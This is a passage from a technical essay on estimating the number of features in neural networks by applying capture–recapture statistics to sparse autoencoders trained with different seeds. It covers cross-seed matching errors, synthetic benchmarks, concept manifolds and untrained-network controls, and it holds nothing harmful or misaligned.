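The weighted estimate corrects for features that are hard to find, but it is further from the true number of features than the simple estimate is. It treats each latent with a rate of 0.25 as one of four similar features, three of which the run missed. But the plane contains only 20 features, and each run already has 20 latents for them. The correction improves the estimate when a low rate means that a feature is hard to find, but makes it worse when the rate is low for another reason.

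This happens because the data do not determine the directions in the plane. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem about when two dictionaries must be the same. The theorem requires that no activation vector has two different descriptions with k or fewer active latents. Three directions in a plane violate this condition when k is 2 or more, because one of them can be written as a combination of the other two. An SAE with eight active latents can therefore replace a true feature with a mixture of its neighbours and reconstruct the activation just as well.

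### Seven directions in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs find the same region but divide it differently. This can't be the whole explanation in a plane, which can contain at most seven directions that do not match each other. Eight directions around a circle have an average gap of 45 degrees, just under the 45.6 degrees that correspond to a similarity of 0.7, so at least two of them must match.

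Removing duplicates leaves at most seven latents in the plane, no matter how many runs one pools. This limit depends on the threshold, and would be 13 with a threshold of 0.9. Applying the same rule to the 100 true features would also give a count of at most 87, because it would keep at most seven of the 20 in the plane.

Latents that lie in the plane should also match far more often than they did. A random direction in the plane matches any given latent there with a probability of about 25%. If the other run has 20 latents in random directions in the plane, the chance that at least one of them matches is

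$$1 - 0.75^{20} \approx 0.997$$

The observed rate of 0.25 would be expected if the other run had a single latent in the plane, so many of the latents must point partly out of it. Suppose 60% of each latent's squared length lies in the plane and the rest points in an unrelated direction outside. Two such latents have a similarity of at most about 0.6, so they never match, even if their parts in the plane are identical. This fits the team's finding that the regions these latents span are clearly more similar across runs than random regions, though that does not mean the regions coincide.

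The true features are still present in the activations. The team took examples with exactly one active unstable latent and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. Each remainder was close to one of the 20 true features. They grouped the remainders into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres, which were much closer to the true directions. But this method requires knowing in advance how many features there are to find, and a researcher would want to estimate that number.

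### Where the unstable latents of GPT-2 lie

To see whether real dictionaries behave like the synthetic one, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the latents from their 96 GPT-2 runs. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over, giving less weight to dimensions in which the vectors vary little. They compared groups of equal size, since a larger group would tend to spread further:

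| Reappearance rate | Effective rank, as a share of 768 | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | about 450 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | about 500 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | about 620 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | about 620 |

The unstable latents also lie in a similar region from run to run. The directions that best summarise the unstable latents of one run summarise those of another almost as well. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors did nearly as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every unstable latent and mislabels no stable ones, levelled off at about 0.7. Labelling every latent as unstable would score about 0.2.

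These results support a shared region, but one with far more dimensions than a plane. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would already contain 59% of the squared length of an average vector in this layer. A flat space of 450 dimensions also has room for more than 10⁶⁰ directions without any two of them matching, and two random directions almost never match. If runs can settle on any direction in such a space, nearly every unstable latent will look new, and the pooled count will keep growing as more SAEs are trained.

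Evidence from other models also suggests that unstable latents are uncrowded. Those in Pythia-70M tend to be isolated, whereas twenty latents in a plane would be very crowded. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that this pattern became stronger when stability was defined using more than three seeds, with crowding alone predicting stability at an AUROC of 0.857.

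However, a long list of real features, such as word fragments, could produce the same geometry. If the fragments all lie in one part of the activation space, each run's selection of them will lie there too, and a classifier trained on latents from one run will also work on latents from another. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results show one way instability can arise and do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The two explanations imply very different feature counts, and we cannot distinguish them using effective rank or the transfer between runs.

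An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that reconstruction only weakly constrains the decoder directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started each decoder vector in a random direction and kept its similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above during training. These restricted SAEs lost only about 6% of the explained variance of fully trained ones, and their latents had equally good explanations.

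In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. If all starting directions are equally likely, even the closest of the 73,728 latents could turn only far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.67 to the feature. Two restricted runs would then share almost no latents at a threshold of 0.7, and the estimate F/s would be enormous, but the problem would barely show in the usual scores.

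### Concepts that vary continuously

Some concepts have no natural set of separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation vectors for such a concept lie along a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the model seems to use this structure.

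A few latents that are active together can capture a whole manifold if they span the flat space that contains it. Many latents can also tile the manifold, with each responding to a small part of it. The SAEs that the team trained on Llama mostly fell between these two cases, with many partly redundant latents per manifold. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade.

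Two runs could place such latents at different points along the curve and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect seeds to disagree, and that the different dictionaries can be equally valid. An unmatched latent would then reflect a different way of dividing a concept that both runs represent. Feature splitting affects the count similarly, but a curve has no natural smallest piece at which the splitting could stop.

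The right number of features can be unclear even in synthetic data like theirs. They built 48 manifolds from eight shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, placed them in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 latents on sums of a few of them. One could count 48 features, one for each manifold, or about 120, the number of directions needed to span all the manifolds if each shape sits in the smallest flat space that holds its usual form. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate cannot give either number because it is never below F, which is 512 here, even when the runs agree perfectly.

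Counting manifolds would require grouping latents before matching them. Cosine similarity groups latents poorly, because latents that cover different parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents by which ones are active together or exclude each other. They recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. One could then apply capture–recapture to the groups, but they consider such grouping an unreliable workaround because some latents respond to parts of several concepts.

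Manifolds can also cause SAEs to miss features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), ReLU SAEs trained on points around a circle slightly reduced their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active less often. The paper warns that SAEs may do this instead of learning rarer features. The extra latents for a common concept would then inflate the feature count, while rare features that no run learned would be missing from it.

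### Features that every run misses

Under Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, every run may find only the same common features. If every run finds the same 60 of 100 features, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 60, and more runs do not help. No feature appears in only one run, so Good–Turing predicts that the next run will find nothing new, and the Chao lower bound is also 60. That bound is correct, but a researcher could easily mistake the perfect agreement for evidence that the list is complete.

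Korznikov and colleagues tested how strongly SAEs favour frequent features. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. In one version, all features were equally frequent. In the other, which they consider more realistic, the most frequent features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three inputs in a million.

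When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. With unequal frequencies, it recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%. (In a Matryoshka SAE, nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input.) All four types explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. If TopK recovered exactly the most frequent 43%, the features it missed would make up only 1.4% of all feature activations, so learning them would improve its reconstruction very little.

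The table shows how many features capture–recapture would estimate if two runs recovered the same features and none of their other latents matched. The true number is 3,200.

| SAE type | Features recovered | F/s, all latents | Estimate from recovered features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | about 7,400 | about 1,400 |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7–9% | 36,000 to 46,000 | 220 to 290 |

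Including the unmatched latents makes the estimate too high, by a factor of more than ten for three of the four types. Leaving them out makes it too low by a similar factor for the same types. Removing false entries, the usual advice for improving such an estimate, replaces one large error with another here, because cleaning the dictionaries does not add the features they are missing.

The exact percentages probably do not carry over to language models. When the synthetic features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered nearly all of them. The two types behaved almost identically in GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues found 9.7% unstable latents with BatchTopK and 9.8% with TopK, and the same explained variance. Shi and colleagues also caution against treating recovery percentages from different synthetic tests as a common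 rate, since the tests differ in their data, SAE types and matching rules.

### More features than latents

In most synthetic tests, the SAE has as many latents as there are features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents for a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, on the grounds that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. A reliable estimate of the number of features would let researchers check that assumption.

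The benchmark also imitates other properties of language. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a general one such as "dog" is. Some features tend to occur together. The most frequent feature is active about 800 times as often as the rarest, compared with about 20,000 times in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, so the benchmark may understate how often all runs miss the same features.

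None of the SAE types recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the true feature it resembled most. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Classifiers with access to the correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features accurately. These scores measure how well the latents detect features, not how many different features a dictionary contains.

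A run can represent at most a quarter of the 16,384 features. If every feature had the same detection probability, two perfect runs would share 25% of their latents and the estimate would be correct. If both runs learned the 4,096 most frequent features, they would share all their latents and the estimate would be 4,096. The experiments used five seeds per setting, so the overlap between these runs would show where real SAEs fall between the two extremes.

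The benchmark also shows why we can't count features by measuring how close together their directions are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its 16,384 features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, which has three times as many dimensions. In a wide network, adding features hardly increases the similarity between a typical feature and its nearest neighbour.

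A small dictionary can also contain blends of features, and so can one that allows too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a toy model with five features, of which two were active on average, and allowed the SAE only 1.8 active latents. Four of the five latents each took on part of another feature that often occurred with its own feature, even though training started from the correct directions.

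Such blends can lower the loss. In a larger model with 50 features, about 11 are active on average. With only five latents allowed at a time, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions. Training therefore favors blends in every run. If two runs learned the same blends in the five-feature model, the estimate would be five, which is the correct number even though four of the latents are wrong.

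### Agreement as a sign that a latent is real

Before the large multi-seed experiments, researchers had used agreement between runs as evidence that individual latents were real features. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* that a feature learned by several SAEs is more likely to be a real feature of the data. They tested this on 512 known features in 256 dimensions, using two TopK SAEs with 512 latents each. A latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature.

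Agreement was therefore informative but far from conclusive. The main exception was a small cluster of latents that both SAEs learned but resembled no true feature. Each SAE had about 15 of them in some runs and about 5 in others. These latents were rarely active. The team could detect the worse starting weights early in training and draw new ones, which raised the correlation to 0.668. In a capture–recapture estimate, these latents would count as features that both surveys found, and the overlap could not be used to distinguish them from true features.

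The team then added a penalty for learning dissimilar latents, and the SAEs recovered more of the true features. This is useful for training, but it means the runs are no longer independent surveys.

Song and colleagues tested agreement across a whole dictionary. They used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and SAEs with 16 latents. Across five seeds, the average similarity between matched latents rose during training along with the average similarity to the true features. The final similarity to the true features was 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty. In this case, high agreement was therefore a good sign that the SAEs had recovered the true features.

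But on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, the opposite of what this result suggests. The theorem that Song and colleagues use also assumes exact reconstruction and a suitable set of examples, and researchers can't count on either with a real network. In the synthetic test, the SAEs even had the correct number of active latents.

### A fair test of the estimate

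Song et al., Marks et al. and Korznikov et al. all gave their SAEs exactly as many latents as there were features. This is reasonable for testing whether SAEs can recover features, but it would be a poor test of capture–recapture. If two runs agree perfectly, the estimate F/s equals F, the number of latents, which is correct only because the experimenter set it to the true number of features.

A fair test would vary the number of true features and the size of the dictionary separately. If the number of features increases from 8,192 to 16,384 to 32,768 while the dictionary size is fixed, a good estimate should double at each step. If the number of features is fixed and the dictionary increases from 2,048 to 4,096 to 8,192 latents, the estimate should stay the same. The person who calculates the estimate should not know the true number, since they could adjust the result by changing the threshold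 or how they treat rarely active latents.

*SynthSAEBench* makes such a test practical. One SAE of the recommended size takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on a single H100 GPU. With 20 seeds for each of the nine combinations, training all 180 SAEs would take roughly 60 hours at that speed, though the larger settings would be slower. One could then compare the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, the Chao bound and the weighted count on the same data.

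The synthetic data should also include the difficulties described above: features so rare that most runs miss them, features that share a low-dimensional region, and features that vary continuously. For the continuous ones, the experimenters would have to decide beforehand what counts as one feature. They should also vary the data order between some runs, since runs that share an order may agree too much.

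For each combination, the test should report how many latents resemble no true feature, how many true features have several latents, and how many true features no run finds. These counts are needed because false latents and missed features can cancel out in the total. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, a researcher who removed some but not all of the unmatched TopK latents could get 3,200 by luck.

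*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) runs a similar check. It trains SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and tests whether their scores on common benchmarks correlate with how well they recover the true features. Correlation isn't enough to validate a count, because an estimate that was always ten times too high would correlate perfectly with the true number. The test must also check how often the stated interval contains the true number.

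## A control with an untrained transformer, and errors in matching

Besides using synthetic data, one can test the estimate by training SAEs on a network that has learned no features. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with a GPT-2 that had random initial weights, using the same SAE settings as their main experiment. They call the test a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

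A large share of latents from the trained network stayed stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds, whereas the stable share was far smaller for the untrained network and unstable latents dominated. Automatic explanations would not reliably have revealed this difference, because latents from the untrained network could still get high detection scores.

### Clear explanations without learned features

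Heap et al. tested explanations on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. In another, they used the weights Pythia had before training.

Heap et al. trained TopK SAEs on every version and had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 latents from each SAE. Llama then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the right ones. For the largest Pythia model, the scores with random weights overlapped with those of the trained model. When they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

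The result is weaker for small models. Scores with random weights were relatively low for Pythia-70M, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones well.

A random network still receives the same vector each time a given token appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token. In the random versions of the largest model, Heap et al. found latents for "trainers", "small" and "tasks", which are easy to explain because they respond to a single word. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few.

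Many of the unstable latents in trained GPT-2 respond to fragments of words, and an SAE can find latents like these in an untrained network too. This weakens the case for counting an unmatched latent as a missed feature just because its explanation scores well.

### The estimate for an untrained network

Gerasimov and colleagues plot the stable and unstable shares for the untrained GPT-2 but don't give numbers. Low overlap always produces a large estimate. If two runs shared 2% of their 16,384 latents, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 819,000 features, compared with 21,800 for the trained network. If they shared 1%, it would be 1.6 million. These totals and those below are new calculations.

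An SAE can still find tokens in an untrained network, but the vocabulary is probably too small to explain the result. Each unstable latent reappears in at most 5% of runs, so it counts as about 20 features or more. If more than half of the latents are unstable, that makes at least 160,000 features, while GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens. The activations also depend on a token's position and the words before it, which gives an SAE many other ways to divide them up, but none of these reflects anything the network learned.

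A high estimate can therefore come from a network with many rare features or from one where each SAE run learns its own directions. The control does not show which of these explains the 9.8% of latents that are unstable in trained GPT-2. The stable latents probably reflect something the network learned, because a large stable group appeared only with the trained weights, although the architecture and SAE settings were the same in both cases.

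*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* instead uses random dictionaries as its baseline and reports their score next to every stability score. With limited computing power and stored activations, the similarity between decoder vectors stayed within 1.5% of this baseline even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. A feature count estimated from such runs would be very large and almost unrelated to the network.

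### Animals that nobody will see again

Ecologists have a similar problem when they identify animals from DNA. If a laboratory misreads one sample, the sample appears to come from a new animal. Later samples are unlikely to match it, so the records show an extra animal seen only once and miss a sighting of the real one.

*Effects of Photo and Genotype-Based Misidentification Error on Estimates of Survival* (Winiarski and McGarigal, 2016) calls the failure to match two samples from the same animal a false rejection error. In its simulations, such errors made estimates of survival and detection less accurate, especially in short studies with few animals.

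Sequencing errors have the same effect on counts of microbial species. A misread piece of DNA can look like a species that appears only once in a sample, called a singleton. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) warns that these spurious singletons seriously affect conclusions about diversity.

Suppose a survey finds 100 species once and 20 species twice. The Chao bound, f₁²/(2f₂), gives 250 unseen species. If the researchers fail to match the two sightings of two species, they will count 104 species once and 18 twice, and the bound rises to 300. If they instead count 50 nonexistent species once each, in addition to the original 100, the bound rises to 563.

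Both errors can occur with SAEs. The similarity between two latents for the same feature may fall below the threshold, or a latent may have no match because it is specific to its run.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) addresses another weakness of singletons, that their number fluctuates in small samples. Its correction pulls an unstable estimate towards the middle of its possible range. For the nine Pythia dictionaries, Good–Turing predicts that about 35% of a tenth dictionary would be new. With the settings used in all the paper's experiments, the correction would change this figure by less than half a percentage point. Each Pythia dictionary has more than 11,000 singletons, so chance fluctuations matter little compared with false entries.

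### Estimating how many singletons are false

*Non-Invasive Genetic Mark-Recapture as a Means to Study Population Sizes*, a study of Eurasian otters, assumes that some errors remained in its DNA data after checking. The researchers used a model by Lukacs and Burnham that adds a parameter α, the probability of identifying a sample correctly. They estimated α along with the population size and the probability of capture.

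A simple version for three surveys shows how the data can contain information about errors. Suppose that every real species has the same detection probability p and that a false species never appears twice. The expected numbers of species on two and on three lists are then 3p²(1−p)N and p³N, so their ratio gives p:

$$\frac{f_2}{f_3} = \frac{3(1-p)}{p}$$

Once p and N are known, one can calculate how many real species should appear on exactly one list. Any surplus consists of errors.

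If the unmatched shares in EleutherAI's three-run comparison, 47% with two runs and 35% with three, hold for every SAE, about 34,400 features appear in exactly one run, 11,800 in two and 13,400 in all three. The ratio of the last two counts gives p = 0.77. At that value, only about 3,500 real features should appear in exactly one run and 340 in none.

| | Surplus singletons are errors | All singletons are real |
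|---|---|---|
| Real features found in one run | 3,500 | 34,400 |
| Features found in two or three runs | 25,200 | 25,200 |
| Features no run found | 340 | at least 33,000 |
| Total | about 29,000 | at least 93,000 |

The first column implies that nearly a third of each dictionary consists of latents peculiar to that run, while the second implies that many features are hard to find. Both fit the same three runs, because either errors or unequal detection can produce a surplus of singletons. The otter researchers fitted models that included both errors and individual differences in capture, but three runs give only three counts, too few to determine both the error rate and a distribution of detection probabilities.

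Chiu and Chao do not assume any particular distribution. They discard the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from the counts of species seen two, three and four times, so those three counts must be reliable.

The underlying idea is that the frequencies of repeated sightings limit the number of single ones. For three lists, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the Chao bound gives

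$$f_1 \ge \frac{f_2^2}{3f_3}$$

With EleutherAI's counts, this is again about 3,500. The first column therefore gives a lower bound on the total without using any latent found in only one run. This is much safer than 93,000, but it could be far too low if most unmatched latents are real.

Applying the same correction to the 96 GPT-2 runs would require the numbers of features found in exactly two, three and four runs, which Gerasimov and colleagues combine in their unstable group. Those counts may not be reliable either. If runs learn arbitrary directions within a shared region, some of those directions will match by accident, and Marks and colleagues found latents that two SAEs both learned but that resembled no true feature.

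Even a correct estimate of the error rate doesn't identify the false entries. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, a study of insect diversity, applied Chiu and Chao's method by removing the estimated surplus of singletons at random. The researchers also had to adjust the method because it could give negative numbers when data were sparse. Random removal can make a total more accurate, but it would not show which SAE latents to trust.

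Removing every singleton is simpler but creates the opposite error. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, DADA2 removes singletons and DEBLUR keeps them, so the estimated number of microbes depends on the software. Without singletons, the Chao bound adds no missing species to the observed count. Keeping only SAE latents with a match in another run would have the same effect.

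### Missed and false matches between two runs

The effect of matching errors on a pair of runs is easier to calculate. Let β be the share of true matches that fall below the threshold, and φ the probability that a latent with no true counterpart passes it anyway. If the true shared fraction is s, the observed one is

$$s_{obs} = (1-\beta)\,s + \varphi\,(1-s)$$

Solving for s gives

$$s = \frac{s_{obs}-\varphi}{1-\beta-\varphi}$$

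Paulo and Belrose's pair of Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. If the threshold rejected a tenth of the true matches, the true shared fraction is 0.42/0.9, or 46.7%, and the estimated number of features falls from 78,000 to 70,200. The other rows show the estimate if 5% of latents without a counterpart also passed the threshold.

| Error rates | True shared fraction | Estimated total | Missed by both runs |
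|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 42.0% | 78,000 | 26,200 |
| β = 0.1 | 46.7% | 70,200 | 20,000 |
| φ = 0.05 | 38.9% | 84,100 | 31,400 |
| β = 0.1, φ = 0.05 | 43.5% | 75,300 | 24,000 |

The total changes by at most a tenth, but the number of features that both runs missed is more sensitive. For both dictionaries to contain the same features, missed matches would have to be far more common, with the threshold rejecting 58% of true matches.

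False matches seem to be rare at a threshold of 0.7. No pair reached that threshold in the random-rotation check from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, so φ is close to zero for unrelated dictionaries. The check doesn't rule out false matches between related features.

The rate of missed matches is less certain. Paulo and Belrose found an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder vectors were matched to the same partner, compared with 0.33 for the rest. The 0.72 average is close to the threshold, which suggests that many of the pairs behind it fall below the threshold. Some of these could be the same feature learned imprecisely and others could be related but different features, and we can't tell which from similarity alone.

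The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters much less. The two methods agree so closely on GPT-2 that switching between them can change the estimate of 21,800 features by only about 2%.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold excludes more false matches but also rejects more true ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher threshold reduced the stable share and increased the unstable share for each SAE type they tested on GPT-2, but the order of the types stayed the same. Comparisons between types are therefore safer than any single count. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the exact size and membership of the stable and unstable groups depend on the threshold and on where one draws the line between the groups.

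The threshold matters most when few latents match. In the Pythia-70M SAEs with 256 active latents per token, 1.0% to 4.4% of latents had a match at a threshold of 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also tried a lower threshold, based on how similar a latent is to randomly chosen other latents. This raised the matched share to between 12.6% and 15%, which lowers F/s from at least 186,000 features to between 55,000 and 65,000.

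However, the researchers set this threshold at the 95th percentile of the random comparisons, so 5% of those comparisons would pass, and some of the additional matches may be false. The SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents had much clearer matches, with shares between 65.7% and 83.5%.

A fixed threshold also treats a similarity of 0.69 as a miss and 0.71 as a match, although the two provide almost the same evidence. Geneticists have developed matching methods that account for this uncertainty. Sethi, Linden and colleagues (2016) assess one in *Accurate recapture identification for genetic mark–recapture studies with error-tolerant likelihood-based match calling*. It combines the probability of each possible true genotype with the probability of observing the recorded genotype, allowing for errors. A clustering algorithm then groups the samples that appear to come from the same animal.

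Clustering could resolve SAE matches that are inconsistent across three or more runs. The probabilities would be harder to obtain, because a researcher would need to know how much a single feature's direction varies between runs, which requires a way to recognise the feature other than by its direction.

### Checking whether matched latents activate together

Activations provide such evidence. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that matched latents in Pythia-70M usually activate on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The median was at most 0.03 when a latent was compared with its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary or with a random latent of similar activation frequency.

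Agreement was highest where many latents point in similar directions, which is where one might expect more mistaken matches. At 64 active latents, the correlation was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 with the matches in both other runs left the accuracy of the paper's stability predictions almost unchanged.

This is good evidence that few of the accepted matches are false. It is weaker evidence about missed matches, because the test covered only latents that had already passed the similarity threshold. To estimate β, one would search for unmatched latents that activate on the same tokens as a latent in another run. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 and an activation correlation of 0.9 would be a likely missed match. As the paper acknowledges, agreement in activations still wouldn't establish that the two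 latents affect the network in the same way.

### Checking whether matched latents do the same thing

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* directly tests whether matched latents have similar effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The experiment subtracts one latent's contribution from a layer, runs the remaining layers and records how the output changes. It then does the same with that latent's match from another SAE. The pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

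Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when the matches were shuffled. Another check kept every decoder vector but swapped the encoder vectors within an SAE. All pairs then had a decoder similarity of 1, but none passed, because the latents activated on different parts of the images.

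A simpler comparison uses only the contributions at the edited layer. Let c be the similarity of the two decoder vectors, ρ the cosine similarity of their activations across image tokens, and r the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The squared difference between the contributions, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

A pair passes this comparison if the result is at most 0.25. The result is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 would fail even if they activated on exactly the same tokens. This comparison correctly predicted the outcome of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting on the first set of test images.

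Using the pass rate as the shared fraction would give an estimate between 1.4 and 8.3 times the dictionary size. This stricter standard suits counting latents that researchers can swap between SAEs without changing the effect of removing them. It would be too strict for counting features, since two imprecise versions of one feature can fail the test. A feature that the other SAE has split across several latents can also fail, so the experiment also tries replacements made from several of that SAE's latents.

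Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 submission to the journal TMLR, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which compares matching methods including cosine similarity and optimal transport. Optimal transport looks for the way to turn one dictionary into the other with the least total change. The benchmark tests the matches by removing latents and substituting one for another. If such tests also included the pairs that each method rejects, they could provide the rate of missed matches that the correction for two runs requires.
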